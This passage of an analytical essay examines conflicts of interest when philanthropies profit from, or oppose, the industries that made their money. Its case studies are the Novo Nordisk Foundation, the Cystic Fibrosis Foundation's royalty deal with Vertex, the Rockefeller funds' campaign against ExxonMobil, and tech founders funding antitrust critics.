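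The Novo Nordisk Foundation's website says that it "operates independently of any economic and political interests" and notes that the Danish Business Authority monitors it. The foundation is plausibly independent of politicians and outside donors, but not of economic interests, because two companies account for about two-thirds of its wealth and the same person chairs the foundation and one of those companies.

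People also move between the drug companies and the foundations that own them. In November 2026, B.T.'s *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden* reported that Novo Nordisk's departing finance chief would become head of the Lundbeck Foundation, which has large stakes in several drug and health companies. Someone who knows the industry is a sensible choice to oversee those stakes, but may not want the industry to earn less.

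Health bodies have been far more relaxed about money from industrial foundations than about tobacco money. The WHO, which refused to work with the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, signed an agreement in 2025 for up to DKK 380 million from the Novo Nordisk Foundation over four years. Part of the money is for work on the diseases that Novo Nordisk treats. The difference is mostly reasonable, since Novo Nordisk sells lifesaving insulin rather than cigarettes. But the WHO also advises governments on which medicines to buy, so it has reason to be careful about taking money from a drug maker's owner.

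A foundation could in theory use its control for reform. Suppose the Novo Nordisk Foundation made Novo Nordisk cut its prices in poor countries, at a cost of DKK 10 billion a year, about a tenth of the company's 2025 profit. The foundation would bear only a little over a quarter of the loss. It could think of its share as a grant, quite possibly a better one than many it makes now. The other shareholders would bear the rest, and they would object because they hadn't agreed to give anything away. A foundation that owned the whole company would have no other shareholders to object, but it would bear the full cost.

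A foundation that controls one company also does not control its competitors. If the company sells less of a harmful product as a reform, customers may buy it from someone else, and the foundation will have less money for grants and less influence in the industry.

Shipping probably has the closest thing to a foundation that owns a company in order to improve an industry. Eldar and Ørberg describe DNV, a Norwegian company that sets technical standards and certifies safety in shipping and energy, including where regulation is weak. A foundation holds all the votes and puts the profits into research and public safety. The Lloyd's Register Foundation in Britain has a similar company. No outside investors have votes they could use to press for higher profits, and the company earns its money from safety work, so purpose and profit conflict less than they would at a brewer. They can still conflict,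 because the firms that need certificates are the customers, and a strict certifier may lose business to a lenient one.

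## Share in the industry's profits, as the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation did

A charity can share in a company's profits without owning or controlling it. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, an American patients' charity, put about $150 million into a company's drug research in return for a percentage of later sales, an approach known as venture philanthropy. In 2014 it sold its right to those payments for $3.3 billion. The company charged around $300,000 a year for the first drug, so the charity gained from a high price that patients, insurers and governments had to pay.

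### The two contracts

Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease that clogs the lungs with thick mucus and leads to repeated infections. It affects about 30,000 Americans. When a group of parents started the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation in 1955, children with the disease lived to about five. Scientists found the gene responsible in the 1980s, but drug companies had little interest in a disease with so few patients. Robert Beall, the foundation's chief executive, offered to pay companies to look for drugs. Only two returned his calls, according to the foundation's *Our Venture Philanthropy Model*.

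In May 2000 the foundation signed a contract with Aurora Biosciences, a San Diego company that could test large numbers of chemicals quickly. Bioprocess Online's *Aurora Biosciences Receives Funding from the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation* (2000) reported that the contract was worth about $30 million over five years, and up to $46.9 million if the research went well. The foundation now says it was $40 million. Some of the money came from TOBI, an antibiotic that was an earlier success with the same model.

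Vertex Pharmaceuticals bought Aurora for $592 million in 2001. Vertex's founder, Joshua Boger, later said the cystic fibrosis work "wasn't even in the top 10 things" that interested him about Aurora, according to BioSpace's *How Vertex’s Long-Term $500K Gamble Paid Off with a $30 Billion Return*. The foundation kept paying Vertex to do this work, including about $21 million for 2004 and 2005.

The foundation's rights changed over time. Its 2000 contract with Aurora Biosciences gave it a worldwide licence to make and sell cystic fibrosis drugs that came out of the work, or to pass that right to another company. The foundation first had to make a series of payments to Aurora, and it could lose the licence if it took too long.

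A new contract replaced this one in 2004. Vertex Pharmaceuticals' *Form 10-Q/A* (2011) reproduces it with the sensitive figures blacked out. Vertex got the exclusive right to sell the drugs, and the foundation got royalties starting at 4% of net sales. The foundation also took part in joint research committees. If Vertex stopped work on a type of drug for more than 180 days before having a product, the foundation could in most cases take over the compounds. So the foundation had some power to keep a drug in development, but it had given up the chance to choose who sold it.

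### How a royalty became $3.3 billion

A royalty right gives its owner a percentage of a product's sales. The foundation's rates ranged from single digits to "sub-teen" percentages, according to BioCentury's *Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, Royalty Pharma deal* (2014). For a patient whose drug cost $300,000 a year, the foundation would have received $12,000 at the lowest rate, 4%, and $30,000 at 10%.

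The owner of a royalty can sell it to an investor for cash. Suppose a charity expects $100 million a year for ten years. An investor who wants an 8% return would pay about $670 million for that today. The investor then bears the loss if a better drug appears and sales collapse, or if the company cuts its price, so a sale can end the charity's financial interest in keeping the price high.

US regulators approved Vertex's first cystic fibrosis drug, Kalydeco, in 2012. It worked for only about 4% of patients, but Vertex was testing drug combinations that might help many more. In November 2014 the foundation sold its royalties on all of these drugs to the investment company Royalty Pharma. Royalty Pharma (2014) called it the largest purchase of drug royalties ever. Beall said on the radio programme The Diane Rehm Show (2014) that the royalties would have taken years to arrive and that the foundation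 wanted to spend the money on research right away.

The $3.3 billion was 22 times the $150 million the foundation had committed, a return of about 25% a year even if it had paid all of that in 2000. KFF Health News, summarising a New York Times report, put the sum at 20 times the foundation's budget for the previous year, which implies a budget of about $165 million. The foundation was raising $130 million a year from donors, so it would have needed about 25 years to collect as much from them.

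The foundation kept part of its royalty interest when it sold the rest in 2014. RARE Daily's *Royalty Pharma Acquires Remaining Royalty Interest in Vertex’ CF Drugs* (2020) explains that the buyer owed it half of the royalties on any sales above $5.8 billion in a calendar year. In November 2020 the foundation sold this remaining interest for $575 million, plus a possible $75 million later. That brought its total to about $3.9 billion, or 26 times what it had put in.

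### What patients gained

*Is the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation a Charity or a Venture Capital Firm?* (2013), a critical blog post, summarises the main trial of Kalydeco, which followed 161 patients for 48 weeks. Lung function improved by about 10% on average in patients who took the drug and hardly changed in those who took a placebo. Serious adverse events affected 24% of patients on the drug and 42% of those on the placebo, but these included flare-ups of the disease, which the drug is supposed to prevent. Without flare-ups and episodes of coughing up blood, the figures were 10% on the drug and 4% on the placebo. The drug clearly helped over a year, though it had risks and was not a cure.

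Beall said that over four years patients on Kalydeco lost lung function much more slowly, and that some had come off transplant lists. Vertex later combined Kalydeco's active ingredient with others in Orkambi and then in Trikafta, a three-drug treatment that helps a much larger share of patients.

The foundation deserves some credit for this. Boger's remark suggests that Vertex would not have chosen cystic fibrosis on its own, and the foundation was paying for the research before Vertex owned the laboratory. Public money also mattered, because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for much of the science behind the drugs. But the NIH rarely takes a drug to market, and nobody else seems to have been offering companies tens of millions of dollars to work on this disease.

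The windfall also paid for more research. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2021) show that it spent $323 million in 2018, about double its budget before the sale. Of that, $101 million went to awards for developing treatments. Donors still gave about $123 million that year, before subtracting the costs of fundraising events, although The New York Times had warned that they might see less need to give.

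### The fight over the price

Kalydeco first cost $294,000 a year. In July 2012, 28 doctors and scientists wrote to Vertex calling the price "unconscionable" and pointing out that it was ten times the total cost of a typical patient's drugs. One signer, Paul Quinton, was a cystic fibrosis researcher who had the disease. Vertex then raised the price by $13,000.

A 2013 Milwaukee Journal Sentinel investigation found that the foundation had paid for new treatment guidelines that strongly recommended Kalydeco. Three of the ten authors worked for the foundation, and four more worked at institutions that received its grants. Eric Campbell, who studies conflicts of interest at Harvard Medical School, said this was no different from a drug company paying for guidelines on its own drug. He was right that it was a conflict of interest, but the recommendation is weak evidence of bias because Kalydeco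 was the only drug of its kind and had done well in a trial.

After the sale, the bioethicist Zeke Emanuel argued in WHYY's *With big money comes big questions for Cystic Fibrosis Foundation* that the windfall came from the drug's high price, not just its success, and that some of the families facing that price had donated to the foundation. If Vertex had charged half as much and sold the same amount, the royalties would have been worth around $1.65 billion less, a difference equal to ten years of the foundation's old budget.

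Prices remained high as Vertex's drugs reached more people. Doctors protested again in 2015 over Orkambi, which cost $259,000 a year (Becker, 2015, *Doctors Criticize Vertex Pharmaceuticals' High Price For Cystic Fibrosis Drugs*). ICER (2018), an American institute that assesses whether treatments are worth their price, accused Vertex of "pricing overreach" that harmed patients.

Most American patients had insurance that covered the drugs. In 2014 Bob Coughlin, who ran the Massachusetts biotechnology industry's trade association and whose son has the disease, said he did not know of one eligible patient who lacked access to Kalydeco. But Patients For Affordable Drugs (2019), a campaign group, described patients who had been unable to stay on their medicines, including a Houston man who could not afford his $1,235 monthly share of the cost.

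In other countries the price could keep a drug away from nearly everyone. In 2016, the body that advises England's health service on value for money decided that Orkambi was not cost-effective. The health service and Vertex then negotiated for years. In January 2019, as members of Parliament prepared for a hearing on the price, patient groups and health professionals wrote to Vertex's chief executive to try to end the dispute, according to Pharmaphorum's *Cystic fibrosis patients lobby Vertex to drop drug prices* (2019). The health service and Vertex reached a deal that October.

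The dispute over Trikafta has been about countries that Vertex does not supply. *Vertex urged to address 'fatal inequality'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a letter to the company from the campaign Vertex Save Us. The campaign asked Vertex to charge affordable prices, provide the drug on compassionate grounds, and license generic manufacturers wherever it had no plans to sell the drug soon.

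### The foundation's reply

Beall agreed that Kalydeco cost too much. The day after the foundation announced the sale, he said on the radio that the foundation was "not at the table" when Vertex set the price. He offered to reduce or give up the royalties if that would bring the price down to a reasonable level.

That offer was worth little to patients. If the royalty was 10% and Vertex had passed on all the saving, the price would have fallen from about $300,000 to $270,000. Beall was right that his charity's share was a small part of the problem, so giving up the royalty could not have solved it.

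His better answer to people who wanted the foundation to spend the windfall on patients' bills was that the money would disappear very quickly. Treating the roughly 1,200 Americans whom Kalydeco could help, at $300,000 a year each, would have used up the $3.3 billion in about nine years. If half of all American patients had taken Orkambi at its full price, the money would have lasted less than a year, and nearly all of it would have gone to Vertex.

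Beall wanted to fund competing drugs instead. The investor Peter Kolchinsky defended this plan in Xconomy's *Rethinking Venture Philanthropy After the Kalydeco Windfall*. He predicted that the cash would speed up more than a dozen early competitors and make treatment cheaper long before Vertex's patents expired. Competition lowers drug prices, but slowly. Four years later, when ICER reviewed the drugs that correct the underlying defect, all three were still Vertex's.

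### Did the royalty affect what the foundation said?

The foundation never asked Vertex for a lower price. Beall told the Journal Sentinel that asking "would have been a deal-breaker". Fierce Biotech's *Is the CF Foundation's $3.3B royalty windfall good or bad for patients?* reports that Quinton thought the foundation should have done more and worried about the appearance of a conflict of interest.

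A charity that had given Vertex a plain grant, with no royalty, might have been just as cautious, because it would still have relied on Vertex to finish the work. The company was testing a drug that could help half of all patients, and a public fight might have made it less willing to work with the foundation. Many patients and donors were also delighted with the foundation. They wanted more drugs quickly, and most of them had an insurer to pay.

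The British patient groups that wrote to Vertex had no part in the foundation's royalty deal, and they were more openly critical. The royalty may have kept the American charity quiet, but differences between the health systems could also explain the contrast. In England the health service refused to pay, so patients could not get Orkambi until the price came down. American patients could often get the drug while the price stayed high. So a charity that cared only about its own members would have had more reason to fight in England.

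Beall criticised the price the day after the sale, but only when an interviewer asked him about it directly, so the timing may not mean that he felt freer to speak. He also described the company's help with co-payments, and programmes that helped patients use their insurance. Both help individual patients, but they also make it easier for the company to keep charging the same price.

The royalty probably mattered more when the foundation negotiated its contracts than after Kalydeco went on sale. The evidence does not show that it changed what the foundation said after that point. A charity that pays for a company's research can ask for a share of sales, a limit on the price, or the right to license another manufacturer. Each is a concession by the company, so a charity that asks for more of one usually gets less of another. Kolchinsky argued that the foundation could not possibly have had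 any leverage over the price. That may be true of 2012, but in 2000 the foundation could bargain with its licence to sell the drugs itself. Using that licence would have been expensive, since someone would have had to pay for large trials, and Aurora might have refused a price limit. In 2004 the foundation accepted royalties and let Vertex control sales.

### Did selling the royalties end the conflict?

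The 2014 sale removed most of the foundation's financial interest in Vertex's prices. If Vertex had halved them the next day, Royalty Pharma would have borne most of the loss. But the foundation kept its half-share of royalties on yearly sales above $5.8 billion. At a royalty rate of 10%, each $1 billion of sales above that threshold would have brought it $50 million. The foundation therefore still had a reason to want very high sales until 2020, six years after it had apparently cashed out, when it sold this remaining share to Royalty Pharma for $575 million.

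A sale also can't undo an earlier conflict of interest. The buyer bases its offer on the prices it expects, so a charity that plans to sell its royalty has a reason to want high prices until it sells. If the foundation had sold before Vertex set Kalydeco's price, it would have received much less, but it could have criticised that price without risking any royalty income.

The foundation also kept funding drug companies, including Pfizer, and keeping rights to some of the resulting inventions. A royalty from one of Vertex's competitors would give the foundation a reason to want Vertex to face competition, but also to want the competitor's price to be high.

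### Charities that use the same model

Other charities also use venture philanthropy, including the Multiple Myeloma Research Foundation, the Muscular Dystrophy Association and the diabetes charity JDRF, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. They should not expect a return like the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's. Christopher Austin, who directed an NIH centre for developing treatments, said in 2014 that drug development fails 99.5% of the time. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation also had the advantage that scientists had already found the gene when it started. According to News Sniffer's *Are risks worth the rewards when nonprofits act like venture capitalists?*, one adviser tells charities that the model is probably wrong for them if they still need to solve a scientific problem.

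Austin also worried about what would happen if the model worked for every rare disease at similar prices. Between 25 and 30 million Americans have a rare disease, and treating them all at $200,000 a year each would cost at least $5 trillion a year in total, which no health system could pay.

Hart suggested that a charity and its partner could develop a drug through a benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh social benefit against profit. The directors could choose a lower price but would not have to. A clause in the research contract would be more reliable. It could limit the price, or require the company to license another manufacturer in countries it does not supply, much as the 2004 contract let the charity take over if Vertex stopped work. The charity could also leave treatment guidelines to people it does not pay, and publish its royalty rates, which Vertex withheld from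 its filing.

Companies may refuse such terms from a small charity that has to beg them to take an interest. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation is no longer in that position. It had $4 billion in assets at the end of 2018, and it needed its investments to cover only about $187 million of that year's spending. It could afford to give up royalties on its next drug in return for a lower price.

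## Sell the shares and oppose the industry, as the Rockefeller funds did

The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation kept working with drug companies after it sold its royalties. Two charities founded by members of the Rockefeller family broke more sharply with the oil industry. They sold their fossil-fuel holdings and paid for journalism and campaigns against ExxonMobil, the largest successor to the company that made the family rich. Before that, some family members had spent more than a decade trying to change ExxonMobil as shareholders.

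### Three charities and one fortune

John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in 1870, and within a few decades it controlled more than 90% of American oil production. In 1911 the Supreme Court split it into 34 companies, two of which later became ExxonMobil. According to New York Magazine's *The Rockefellers vs. the Company That Made Them Rockefellers*, the family "more or less got out of the oil business" at that point, though some heirs still held Exxon shares a century later.

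Rockefeller himself set up the Rockefeller Foundation, which had an endowment of more than $4 billion in 2016, according to ProMarket. Five of his grandsons set up the Rockefeller Brothers Fund in 1940, according to DW's *Rockefeller fund ditches oil*. Bloomberg put that fund's assets at $860 million in 2014. Family members also founded the much smaller Rockefeller Family Fund, which had $130 million in 2016. The three are separate institutions, and only the Brothers Fund and the Family Fund took part in the fight with ExxonMobil.

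### The attempt to change ExxonMobil from inside

Shareholder engagement means keeping shares and using votes, resolutions and talks to change a company. Individual members of the Rockefeller family, not the three charities, did this at ExxonMobil. For more than ten years they met senior executives and urged them to take climate change seriously and invest in clean energy. Neva Rockefeller Goodwin, an economist and great-granddaughter of the founder, told Joselow (2021), in *Why Exxon hates the Rockefellers, its founding family*, that they eventually realised they were talking to public relations staff. She claimed one success. After she told the company that its climate advertisement in The New York Times made it look silly, the advertisement never appeared again.

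When the talks failed, the same relatives turned to shareholder resolutions. The best known, voted on in May 2008, called for an independent chair. Rex Tillerson was both chair and chief executive, and the family thought a separate chair would make the board look harder at long-term risks such as climate change. They were not asking ExxonMobil to pump less oil. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Exxon Mobil is facing shareholder showdown* (2008), Peter O'Neill, who led the family's committee on the company, said he wanted more spending on alternatives but also wanted shareholder value to increase. A family statement quoted in Convenience Store News' *ExxonMobil CEO Dual Roles Safe after Shareholder Vote* praised Tillerson's work as chief executive.

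The resolution won 39.5% of the vote. A similar proposal had won 34.3% in 2006 and 40% in 2007, and Petroleum News' *ExxonMobil boss gets to keep both titles* (2008) noted that support had slipped slightly despite a hard and very public push. Resolutions directly about climate did worse. Common Dreams (2008) reported 30.9% for limiting the company's greenhouse gas emissions and 27.4% for a renewable energy policy. ExxonMobil had also just announced a profit of $40.6 billion, the largest in American history, which didn't help the resolutions.

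The relatives who filed resolutions owned about 332,000 of the company's 5.3 billion shares, according to The Vindicator's *Move fails to split roles of chairman, CEO*. That was 0.006% of the company, worth roughly $30 million at the time. Governance Intelligence reported that big institutions held 52%, and one of them, Barclays Global Investors, had about 700 times as many shares as the relatives who filed. The vote is evidence against the Gates Foundation's argument that a small shareholder is powerless, because investors with far larger stakes backed the proposal. But they had backed it just as strongly the year before, so the Rockefeller name seems to have brought publicity but no extra votes.

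The family members judged that engagement had failed because ExxonMobil defeated every resolution. But the company's public position changed during those years. In 2006 its British subsidiary promised to stop funding groups that misinformed people about climate science, in 2007 Tillerson acknowledged that the planet was warming, and in 2009 he endorsed a carbon tax. In The New York Review of Books, David Kaiser and Lee Wasserman, the Family Fund's president and director, gave the family's talks no credit for this. They suspected that Tillerson feared lawsuits, and that he endorsed a tax to draw support away from a rival climate bill with a better chance of passing. They may be right, but nobody can separate the effect of the family's meetings from that of the legal threats and Barack Obama's election, so the talks may have achieved something even though the votes failed.

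### Selling the shares

Divestment means selling holdings in an industry for reasons of principle or influence. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund announced in September 2014 that it would divest from fossil fuels, citing the "moral tension" between its climate grants and its investments. It started with coal and tar sands, which it promised to cut to less than 1% of the portfolio by the end of the year. The rest took longer because the Fund owned some oil shares through pooled funds it did not control. The Fund's *Fossil Fuel Divestment* puts its total exposure at 6.6% in April 2014 and 0.1% in March 2026. Exposure had already fallen to 1.7% by June 2017 (Rockefeller Brothers Fund, 2017).

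The Family Fund followed in March 2016 with a much angrier announcement. It said it would sell its ExxonMobil holdings immediately, because of what it called the company's "morally reprehensible conduct", and its other fossil-fuel investments as quickly as possible. Quartz's *One of oil’s founding families is divesting from fossil fuels* quotes the fund as saying it could not be associated with a company showing "such apparent contempt for the public interest". The Rockefeller Foundation reportedly opposed divestment at the time, but announced in 2020 that it would divest too.

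Neither of the smaller funds gave up much. Sustainable Brands' *Rockefeller Family, Who Built Fortune on Fossil Fuels, Dumping Oil Stocks* reported that Wasserman put fossil fuels at about 6% of the Family Fund's holdings, which comes to about $8 million. The Brothers Fund had 6.6% of its holdings in fossil fuels, or about $57 million. Sales of that size could hardly affect a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, whatever economic models predict about divestment by many investors together.

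The Brothers Fund also argued that if governments limit warming, fossil fuel companies will have to leave most of their known reserves in the ground, and shares priced on those reserves will lose value. The Fund says its performance since 2014 supports its belief that a portfolio can do well without fossil fuels. But its divestment page gives no rate of return, benchmark or dates beyond "since 2014", so a reader cannot tell whether selling helped or hurt its returns.

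Even a good return for the whole portfolio would not show how divesting affected returns, because the Fund was changing other investments at the same time. Divesting probably had little effect either way. If the holdings it sold would have earned five percentage points a year more than their replacements, the Fund's overall return would have fallen by about a third of a percentage point, or less than $3 million a year. This is reassuring for a foundation with a similar portfolio, but one like the Kellogg Foundation, which had about half its assets in a single company, could not assume the same.

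### Paying for journalism about ExxonMobil

The Family Fund's grants probably did more damage to ExxonMobil than the fund's share sale did. In 2015 the fund gave $200,000 to Columbia University's journalism school, where a team of reporters was investigating what oil companies had known about climate change. The Los Angeles Times began publishing their findings that October. A separate team at the website InsideClimate News had started a similar series in September.

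Joselow reports that a $200,000 grant from the Brothers Fund helped pay for the InsideClimate News series. The Family Fund had also given the website money, but Kaiser and Wasserman wrote in The New York Review of Books that they did not know it was working on the subject. So the Family Fund commissioned only the other investigation.

Both teams found that Exxon's scientists understood the problem early. In 1977 one of them, James Black, told the company's top managers that scientists overwhelmingly blamed fossil fuels for rising carbon dioxide. In 1982 the head of an Exxon laboratory described "a clear scientific consensus" on how much warming to expect. Then in August 1988, two months after a NASA scientist warned Congress about global warming, an Exxon public affairs manager drafted a memo saying the company should "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science.

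The Family Fund wanted a particular answer. Kaiser and Wasserman say they had reasoned beforehand that such a sophisticated company must have known the truth, and that they hoped proof of this would build support for climate policy. Reporters who depend on a funder with such a clear hypothesis could be tempted to confirm it. But readers can check this reporting against the company documents it relied on, which are now public, and two teams reached similar conclusions. InsideClimate News says ExxonMobil has never asked it for a correction.

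ExxonMobil replies that its critics "cherry-picked" the documents. It points out that it kept researching the climate and that one of its scientists published nearly fifty peer-reviewed papers. Kaiser and Wasserman answer that almost no member of the public could have read those papers, while the company's newspaper advertisements reached millions. They also invited ExxonMobil to publish everything New York's attorney general had demanded, which would be the best test of whether its critics had selected documents unfairly.

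### Which came first, the reporting or the investigation?

New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, sent ExxonMobil a subpoena on 4 November 2015, a few weeks after the articles appeared. California opened an investigation in January 2016, and Massachusetts and the Virgin Islands announced theirs in March, according to AIP. It looks as if the Rockefeller grants led to the reporting, which led to the investigations.

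Emails that became public years later complicate this. Fox News obtained them from Government Accountability & Oversight, a group whose lawyer has attacked the climate lawsuits. Wasserman contacted Schneiderman's office in early February 2015 and arranged a meeting at which other activists would present material on ExxonMobil. In March he sent a memo calling for an investigation and a subpoena. Schneiderman's chief of staff raised doubts about the legal argument but said he wanted to find a way forward. In April Wasserman sent a revised version suggesting that the first document requests be made without telling the press.

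So the Family Fund was asking for an investigation about seven months before the first article appeared. The reporting may have given Schneiderman better evidence and more public support, but it did not give him the idea. Kaiser and Wasserman disclosed in 2016 that the Fund had told state attorneys general of its concerns. They did not say when, and in their first article they described Schneiderman as acting after the stories came out. Wasserman told Fox News that the Fund had been open about its contacts before and after the reporting, but readers in 2016 would have had trouble working out the order of events.

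The emails also show that the Fund's small stake in ExxonMobil did not stop it from opposing the company. It asked for the investigation more than a year before it announced the sale of its shares. Selling them did remove an embarrassing inconsistency.

### The conspiracy charge

When the Family Fund announced its sale, an ExxonMobil spokesman said the company wasn't surprised because the Fund was "already funding a conspiracy against us". The company had some evidence of coordination. ExxonMobil's *Understanding the ExxonKnew controversy* (2020) describes a private meeting of activists and a lawyer at the Family Fund's offices in January 2016. According to a leaked memo, one of their goals was to establish "in the public's mind that ExxonMobil is a corrupt institution".

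ExxonMobil sued the attorneys general of New York and Massachusetts in 2016 to stop their investigations. In a later filing, ExxonMobil (2018) alleged that they had conspired with each other and with a coalition of special interests. It also wanted to add claims that the Family Fund had paid for "so-called investigative journalism" to give the attorneys general a pretext. Lamar Smith, who chaired the House science committee, subpoenaed the two attorneys general and eight organisations, including both Rockefeller funds. He accused them of trying to deprive companies and scientists of their right to free speech.

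Kaiser and Wasserman replied in December 2016. They called the charge of conspiracy "absurd", because Americans have always formed associations to press officials for change. A private charity cannot violate the First Amendment, which restrains only governments, and the amendment does not protect fraud. They also wrote that it was up to the attorneys general to decide whether ExxonMobil had broken the law. They thought Smith was the one threatening free speech, since any group that worked with others against a powerful company would now have to worry that Congress might demand its private messages.

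This is a good answer to the legal charge. ExxonMobil was right that its critics were working together, and the later emails showed more coordination than the public knew about in 2016. But to show that this was unlawful, the company needed evidence that the attorneys general acted in bad faith, and a charity's request for an investigation isn't evidence of bad faith.

The dispute was also expensive. Kaiser and Wasserman said the Family Fund could afford the legal fees from Smith's demands, but that similar bills would cripple many smaller groups. A foundation that pays others to confront a large company may also have to help pay their legal fees.

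### What the courts have decided

ExxonMobil lost its case against the attorneys general in March 2018. Judge Valerie Caproni found its allegations of bad faith "implausible". According to KQED, she said the company was "running roughshod over the adage that the best defense is a good offense". According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Exxon Mobil Corp. v. Schneiderman*, she also refused to let the company add the claims about the Family Fund because they would not have saved the case. ExxonMobil appealed.

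New York then lost its own case, in which it accused ExxonMobil of misleading investors about how the company accounted for the cost of future climate rules. Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of New York v. Exxon Mobil Corp* explains that after a 12-day trial in 2019, the court found that the state had not proved that ExxonMobil misled any reasonable investor. Earlier that year, the same court had thrown out ExxonMobil's defences based on official misconduct and conflicts of interest. So the investigation Wasserman had proposed was lawful, as far as the courts could tell, but the resulting case was weak. The judgment concerned what investors were told between 2013 and 2016, and did not decide whether the company had deceived the public about climate science in earlier decades.

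Newer lawsuits make that second claim. From 2015 to 2019, the Rockefeller charities gave more than $3 million to organisations that supported these suits through advocacy, research or litigation, according to figures compiled for Joselow. The Family Fund gave $175,000 of this to EarthRights International, which helped the city of Boulder, Boulder County and another Colorado county sue ExxonMobil and the oil company Suncor in 2018. EarthRights says it never lets funders influence its litigation strategy.

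The Boulder case has reached the US Supreme Court. The companies argue that climate change is a national matter that state law cannot be used to address, and Fortune (2026) reports that the Trump administration supports them. The justices heard the case on 5 October 2026 and have not yet ruled. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, thought the result was uncertain after the hearing. Justice Alito is not taking part, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Suncor Energy (U.S.A.) Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*. If the other eight split evenly, the Colorado ruling that let the case proceed will stand.

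*Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that more than two dozen similar claims could depend on the decision. It was published by Inside Climate News, which the Brothers Fund has long supported. Massachusetts is still pursuing ExxonMobil and disclosed further internal documents this autumn. Even if some of these cases succeed, it will be hard to say how much credit the Rockefeller grants deserve, because many other donors, lawyers and officials have worked on them.

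### Is an heir's criticism more credible?

Stephen Heintz, president of the Brothers Fund, said in 2014 that divesting sent a very important signal to the market, given where the money came from. Quartz also wrote that the family's history gave the Family Fund's attack special weight.

People have good reason to trust a statement more when the speaker stands to lose something by making it. John D. Rockefeller would have risked his own income if he had denounced Standard Oil in 1905. His descendants spoke up more than a century after the company's break-up, when the family's money had long since spread into other businesses. If the Family Fund's fossil-fuel shares had lost half their value, the Fund would have lost about 3% of its assets.

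The family name mainly brought attention, and the heirs had no special knowledge of what ExxonMobil had done. They had met its executives, but the evidence came from company documents and former employees, and any other donor could have paid reporters to find it.

Some of that attention helped ExxonMobil. Joselow reports that the company and its consultants answered the lawsuits by blaming the Rockefellers, and that one consultant stressed that the family got rich from the company it was now attacking. That is a poor argument, since the source of the family's fortune has no bearing on whether a memo from 1988 is genuine. The fact that a Rockefeller paid someone to look for the memo doesn't make it more damning, either.

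The funds had the advantage that ExxonMobil could not punish them financially. It did not pay for their grants, and its collapse would have barely affected their endowments. They had this freedom because the fortune was old and the family had spread it widely.

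## Spend a tech fortune on critics of tech companies

The Rockefeller funds attacked ExxonMobil more than a century after the break-up of Standard Oil, when fossil fuels were only a small part of their investments. Some technology founders have opposed their own industry much sooner. *Anti-Monopoly Money* (Freund, 2019) reports that Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, helped pay for a campaign against monopolies while he was still on eBay's board and among its top shareholders.

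### Where the money went

Chris Hughes, who co-founded Facebook and left in 2007, started that campaign. The New York Times' *Inside Chris Hughes's campaign to break up Facebook* reports that he cashed out nearly $500 million of stock. According to WHYY's *Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes*, he says he sold his shares in 2012 and does not invest in any social media company. In May 2019 he publicly called for the government to break up Facebook, and he lobbied lawmakers and regulators in Washington to do it.

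That October a non-profit he co-chairs launched a $10 million Anti-Monopoly Fund, which was due to run until March 2021. The announcement, Economic Security Project's *Anti-Monopoly Fund to take on corporate influence and rebuild civic power* (2019), does not say how much of the money was his. Omidyar Network, which makes grants and investments for Omidyar and his wife Pam, gave $1 million, and the Ford Foundation lists a grant of the same size. The fund's targets included drug and agricultural companies as well as technology companies. In 2020 the fund gave $1,625,000 to 14 groups, according to BloombergQuint's *Anti-Monopoly Fund Funnels $1 Million into Antitrust Efforts*.

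Omidyar's organisations also worked on specific antitrust cases. In May 2020, Omidyar Network's *Antitrust Experts Raise New Concerns about Google’s Digital Advertising Dominance* (2020) set out a possible case against Google's advertising business. Its *Roadmap for an antitrust case against Facebook* (2020) followed in June. A former Justice Department economist and an Omidyar Network adviser worked on both papers. In December, the Federal Trade Commission and more than 40 state attorneys general sued Facebook for buying or killing off its rivals, and Omidyar Network (2020) pointed out that its Facebook paper had made a similar argument. The paper may have helped, but state officials were already investigating Facebook in 2019.

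In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, leaked internal documents about the company's effects on its users. The Hill's *Ebay founder funding Facebook whistleblower*, summarising a Politico report, says that Omidyar funded Haugen and the public relations firm helping her. His organisation Luminate handled her dealings with the press and governments in Europe. The year before, he had also given $150,000 to Whistleblower Aid, which provided her lawyers.

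Craig Newmark, founder of the classified-ad site Craigslist, has mostly paid for journalism and consumer testing. Fortune (2018) reported that he gave $20 million to launch The Markup, a news site that investigates technology companies, while several other foundations gave much smaller sums. Craig Newmark Philanthropies lists another $6 million for a lab at Consumer Reports that tests digital products. Newmark does not always oppose the big companies, since he and Facebook both donated to the Trust Project, which tries to make news more trustworthy.

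### Does it help that the donors are insiders?

Anamitra Deb of Omidyar Network said that having tech founders among the donors gave the Anti-Monopoly Fund the "credibility of insider knowledge", according to The Washington Post's *Facebook co-founder and critic Chris Hughes spearheads a $10 million ‘anti-monopoly’ fund* (2019). This is only partly convincing, because Hughes left Facebook years before it bought Instagram and WhatsApp, the deals he most wanted to undo, so he had no inside view of them. Haugen had inside knowledge, but she got it from her job rather than from her donors.

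A better argument is that the founders are rich enough to offend companies that many researchers and charities rely on for grants or data. Even so, their spending is small. The Post reported that companies and their lobbying groups had spent $1.7 billion in Washington in about six months, or 170 times the Anti-Monopoly Fund's budget.

### Are they attacking their rivals?

Critics suspect that these donors attack competitors and spare the companies they own. Google made a similar argument when it dismissed criticism from a group called Campaign for Accountability because Oracle, a business rival, was paying for the work. Facebook's marketplace competes with both eBay and Craigslist, so Omidyar and Newmark could also gain from a weaker Facebook. Hughes is harder to accuse of this if, as he says, he owns no social media shares.

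The journalist Glenn Greenwald raised a different objection in *Pierre Omidyar's Financing of the Facebook "Whistleblower" Campaign Reveals a Great Deal*, arguing that the campaign around Haugen aimed to bring online speech under the control of governments and oligarchs. Omidyar's money has no bearing on whether her documents are genuine, just as the Rockefellers' money had none on whether Exxon's memos were, but it did help determine which whistleblower got a professional publicity team.

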